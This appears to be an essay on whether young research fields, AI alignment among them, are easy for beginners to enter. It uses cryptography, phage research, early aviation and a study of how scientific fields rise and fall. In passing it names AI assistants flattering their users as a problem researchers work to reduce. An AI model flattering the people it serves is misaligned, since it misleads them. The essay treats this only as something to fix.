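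Success can be hard to recognise, even in cryptography, because checking that two people end up with the same key is much easier than checking that an eavesdropper won't find it. In 1978 Merkle and Hellman published a public-key system based on the difficulty of packing a bag with items that add up to an exact weight, and Adi Shamir broke it four years later. Experienced people had mistaken a failure for a success, and a beginner would be even more likely to do so. Much of alignment has the same problem. A person can tell at once that an attack got past a filter, but a filter that has stopped every attack so far may still fail against a better attacker.

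### When the problem is fixed

Freedom to choose what to work on seems to have mattered a great deal in the easy cases. Delbrück switched from flies to viruses because flies were too hard. He could do this because he wanted to know how heredity works in general, and no farmer or doctor needed an answer about flies. He also had unusual support. When Vanderbilt University hired him to teach physics in 1940, the Rockefeller Foundation paid half his salary on condition that he had half his time free for biology. Merkle had no such patron and had to drop his course to keep working on his problem.

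People in an applied field have less freedom to choose their problems, because someone needs a particular thing to work. They can still begin with one part of it, a simpler case, or a modest standard of success, but the application limits how useful these are.

An aircraft needs lift, power and control at the same time. Langley's team had solved power better than anyone, but their aircraft still crashed into the river. In phage research, by contrast, working out how fast the virus multiplies counted as a result even before anyone knew what genes were made of. If every newcomer to flight in 1900 had worked on engines because engineers already understood them, the field would have been easy to enter, but nobody would have flown. Cognitive science suggests that people given a free choice tend to stay near what they know. In alignment, this would produce many good results on questions within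 single disciplines and few on whether a complete system can be trusted.

Researchers who study a simpler case are betting that their findings will also hold for the case that matters. Delbrück made this bet on phages before anyone knew that viruses, bacteria and people store hereditary information in much the same chemical way, and he was right. The Wrights assumed that wings a few inches long would behave like full-sized ones, which was close enough to true for their purpose. But air flows somewhat differently around small models, and later engineers built pressurised wind tunnels to correct for this.

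An alignment researcher who studies a small model is similarly betting that the findings will hold for large ones. The evidence so far is mixed. The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found on small models carried over to somewhat larger ones, but Nanda's warning about toy models is a reason for caution. An applied researcher also loses more if the bet fails. If phages had turned out to be unlike everything else, Delbrück would still have learned how phages work, which is worth knowing in biology, but someone who explained a toy network that resembles no real system would have learned much less of value.

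The standard of success matters most. The Wrights' first flight lasted 12 seconds and covered 120 feet, which was enough because people can improve a machine that flies a little. A defence against an intelligent opponent has to meet a higher standard, because an opponent who finds a single gap can use it every time.

A weak answer can still be very useful to researchers, as Merkle's scheme was. An eavesdropper had to work eleven days to read one second's message, but that delay was only a nuisance, and a government would simply have bought more computers. Still, the scheme proved that two people could agree on a key in the open, which the journal's expert had thought foolish, and other people found stronger methods. So a newcomer to a field with a demanding application can contribute something that nobody should rely on in practice. The danger is that users or funders mistake it for a finished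 defence.

How free alignment researchers are therefore depends on what they are trying to align. Someone who wants today's assistants to flatter people less has a problem much like the Wrights'. She can test a method this week, and a partial improvement is worth having. Someone worried about systems more capable than people can't experiment on them, because they don't exist yet or because only a few companies have anything close. She has to study a simpler case and hope the results carry over, and if such a system could do lasting harm the first time it went wrong, she may not get a chance to improve a method that only partly works. A beginner could reasonably find the first job easy to enter and the second very hard.

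### Famous beginnings and forgotten ones

Famous cases are a biased sample for judging whether a field's beginnings are easy. People remember Merkle but not the students whose clever ideas about codes that same year were wrong. Very few of the people who tried to fly succeeded. Percy Pilcher, a British engineer who had built a powered aircraft, died in a glider in 1899 before he could try it.

The bias affects some conclusions more than others. The Wrights' success without degrees shows that a person could succeed that way, however many others failed. Estimating a typical beginner's chances requires knowing how many people tried, and the phage course is the only one of these cases with such a number. About 130 students took the first ten courses, and at least 30 of them, or 23 percent, became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. That seems high for a summer course, but some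 of them had surely decided on the subject before they came.

Delbrück's later career is a useful check, because he tried the same approach again. In the early 1950s he left phages to study how living things sense their surroundings, and chose *Phycomyces*, a fungus with tall stalks that grow towards light and away from nearby objects. He led the research until he died in 1981. He again had a simple organism, annual visitors, a friendly group and workshops at Cold Spring Harbor, which more than 100 people attended over twelve years. Most recruits were physicists. According to Hayes, they made no major breakthrough in understanding the basic mechanism, though neither did people studying other organisms.

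So the course, the openness and the leader weren't enough by themselves. An important disadvantage of *Phycomyces* was that it took several months to produce the offspring that geneticists need, while phages took half an hour. Hayes also reports a suggestion that the group would have progressed faster if it had worked on the fungus's genetics and biochemistry early on, instead of producing many models with little evidence. The physicists had again put off the parent disciplines, and the delay may have set them back more this time.

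A broader check has to include fields whose histories are not well known. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, used about 1.5 million papers posted on one large website up to 2018. Researchers tag each paper they post there with the fields it belongs to, out of 175. Each field's share of the papers tends to rise quickly and fall slowly, so Singh and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to every field and compared papers from the same stage of different fields.

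| | Earliest stage | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| **Authors per paper** | 2 | 4.5 |
| **Fields tagged per paper** | 2.36 | 2.05 |
| **How far authors were through their output** | 8 percent | 60 percent |
| **Papers each author posted in all** | 55 | 27 |
| **Fields each author worked in over a career** | 16.9 | 7.9 |

At first sight, this fits the expectation that young fields are easy, because beginners seem to be well represented when a field is new. Early on, an author who is 8 percent of the way through an eventual 55 papers is on about the fifth. In the latest stage, the comparable author is on about the seventeenth of 27.

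The figures on authors are much weaker than they look, though. Singh and colleagues could follow only authors with an ORCID, a personal identifier introduced in 2012. Someone who wrote one paper in 1995 and then left science never got one. The early authors in the data are therefore mostly people who stayed for decades, which makes an early paper look like the usual start of a long career. Singh and colleagues call this group of authors small and biased. The website also opened only in 1991, so a sixty-year-old professor who first posted a paper that year counts as a beginner.

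Even the greater breadth of the early authors may come from their having written more papers. They worked in about 0.31 fields per paper, nearly the same as the later authors' figure of about 0.29. The count also covers their whole careers, so we don't know whether they had that breadth when they started.

The sample of fields also has gaps. Singh and colleagues kept only 72 of the 175 fields, those with at least ten years of papers and a single peak at least three years from either end of the records. This excludes any field still growing in 2018, such as machine learning. The sample also leaves out ideas that never became fields, because a field had to be established enough to have its own tag. The results mostly cover physics, mathematics and computer science, and don't cover aeronautics or philosophy. Singh and colleagues warn against interpreting the results as causal.

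The result on how fields combine is more reliable, because it comes from the papers and doesn't depend on identifying authors. Singh and colleagues measured how far apart two fields are by how rarely people use their tags together. Papers from a field's earliest stage combined fields that were further apart than chance would predict, but this difference disappeared by the time the field peaked. *Phylomemetic Patterns in Science Evolution* (Chavalarias and Cointet, 2013), which traces how fields descend from one another, likewise describes a typical field as becoming more cohesive after it emerges.

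Alignment's mixture of disciplines is therefore fairly ordinary for a young field. If such a mixture were enough to make early work hard, Jones's model would predict large teams at the start, but the earliest papers in this sample had about two authors each. Part of that gap exists because teams grew almost everywhere over the same years.
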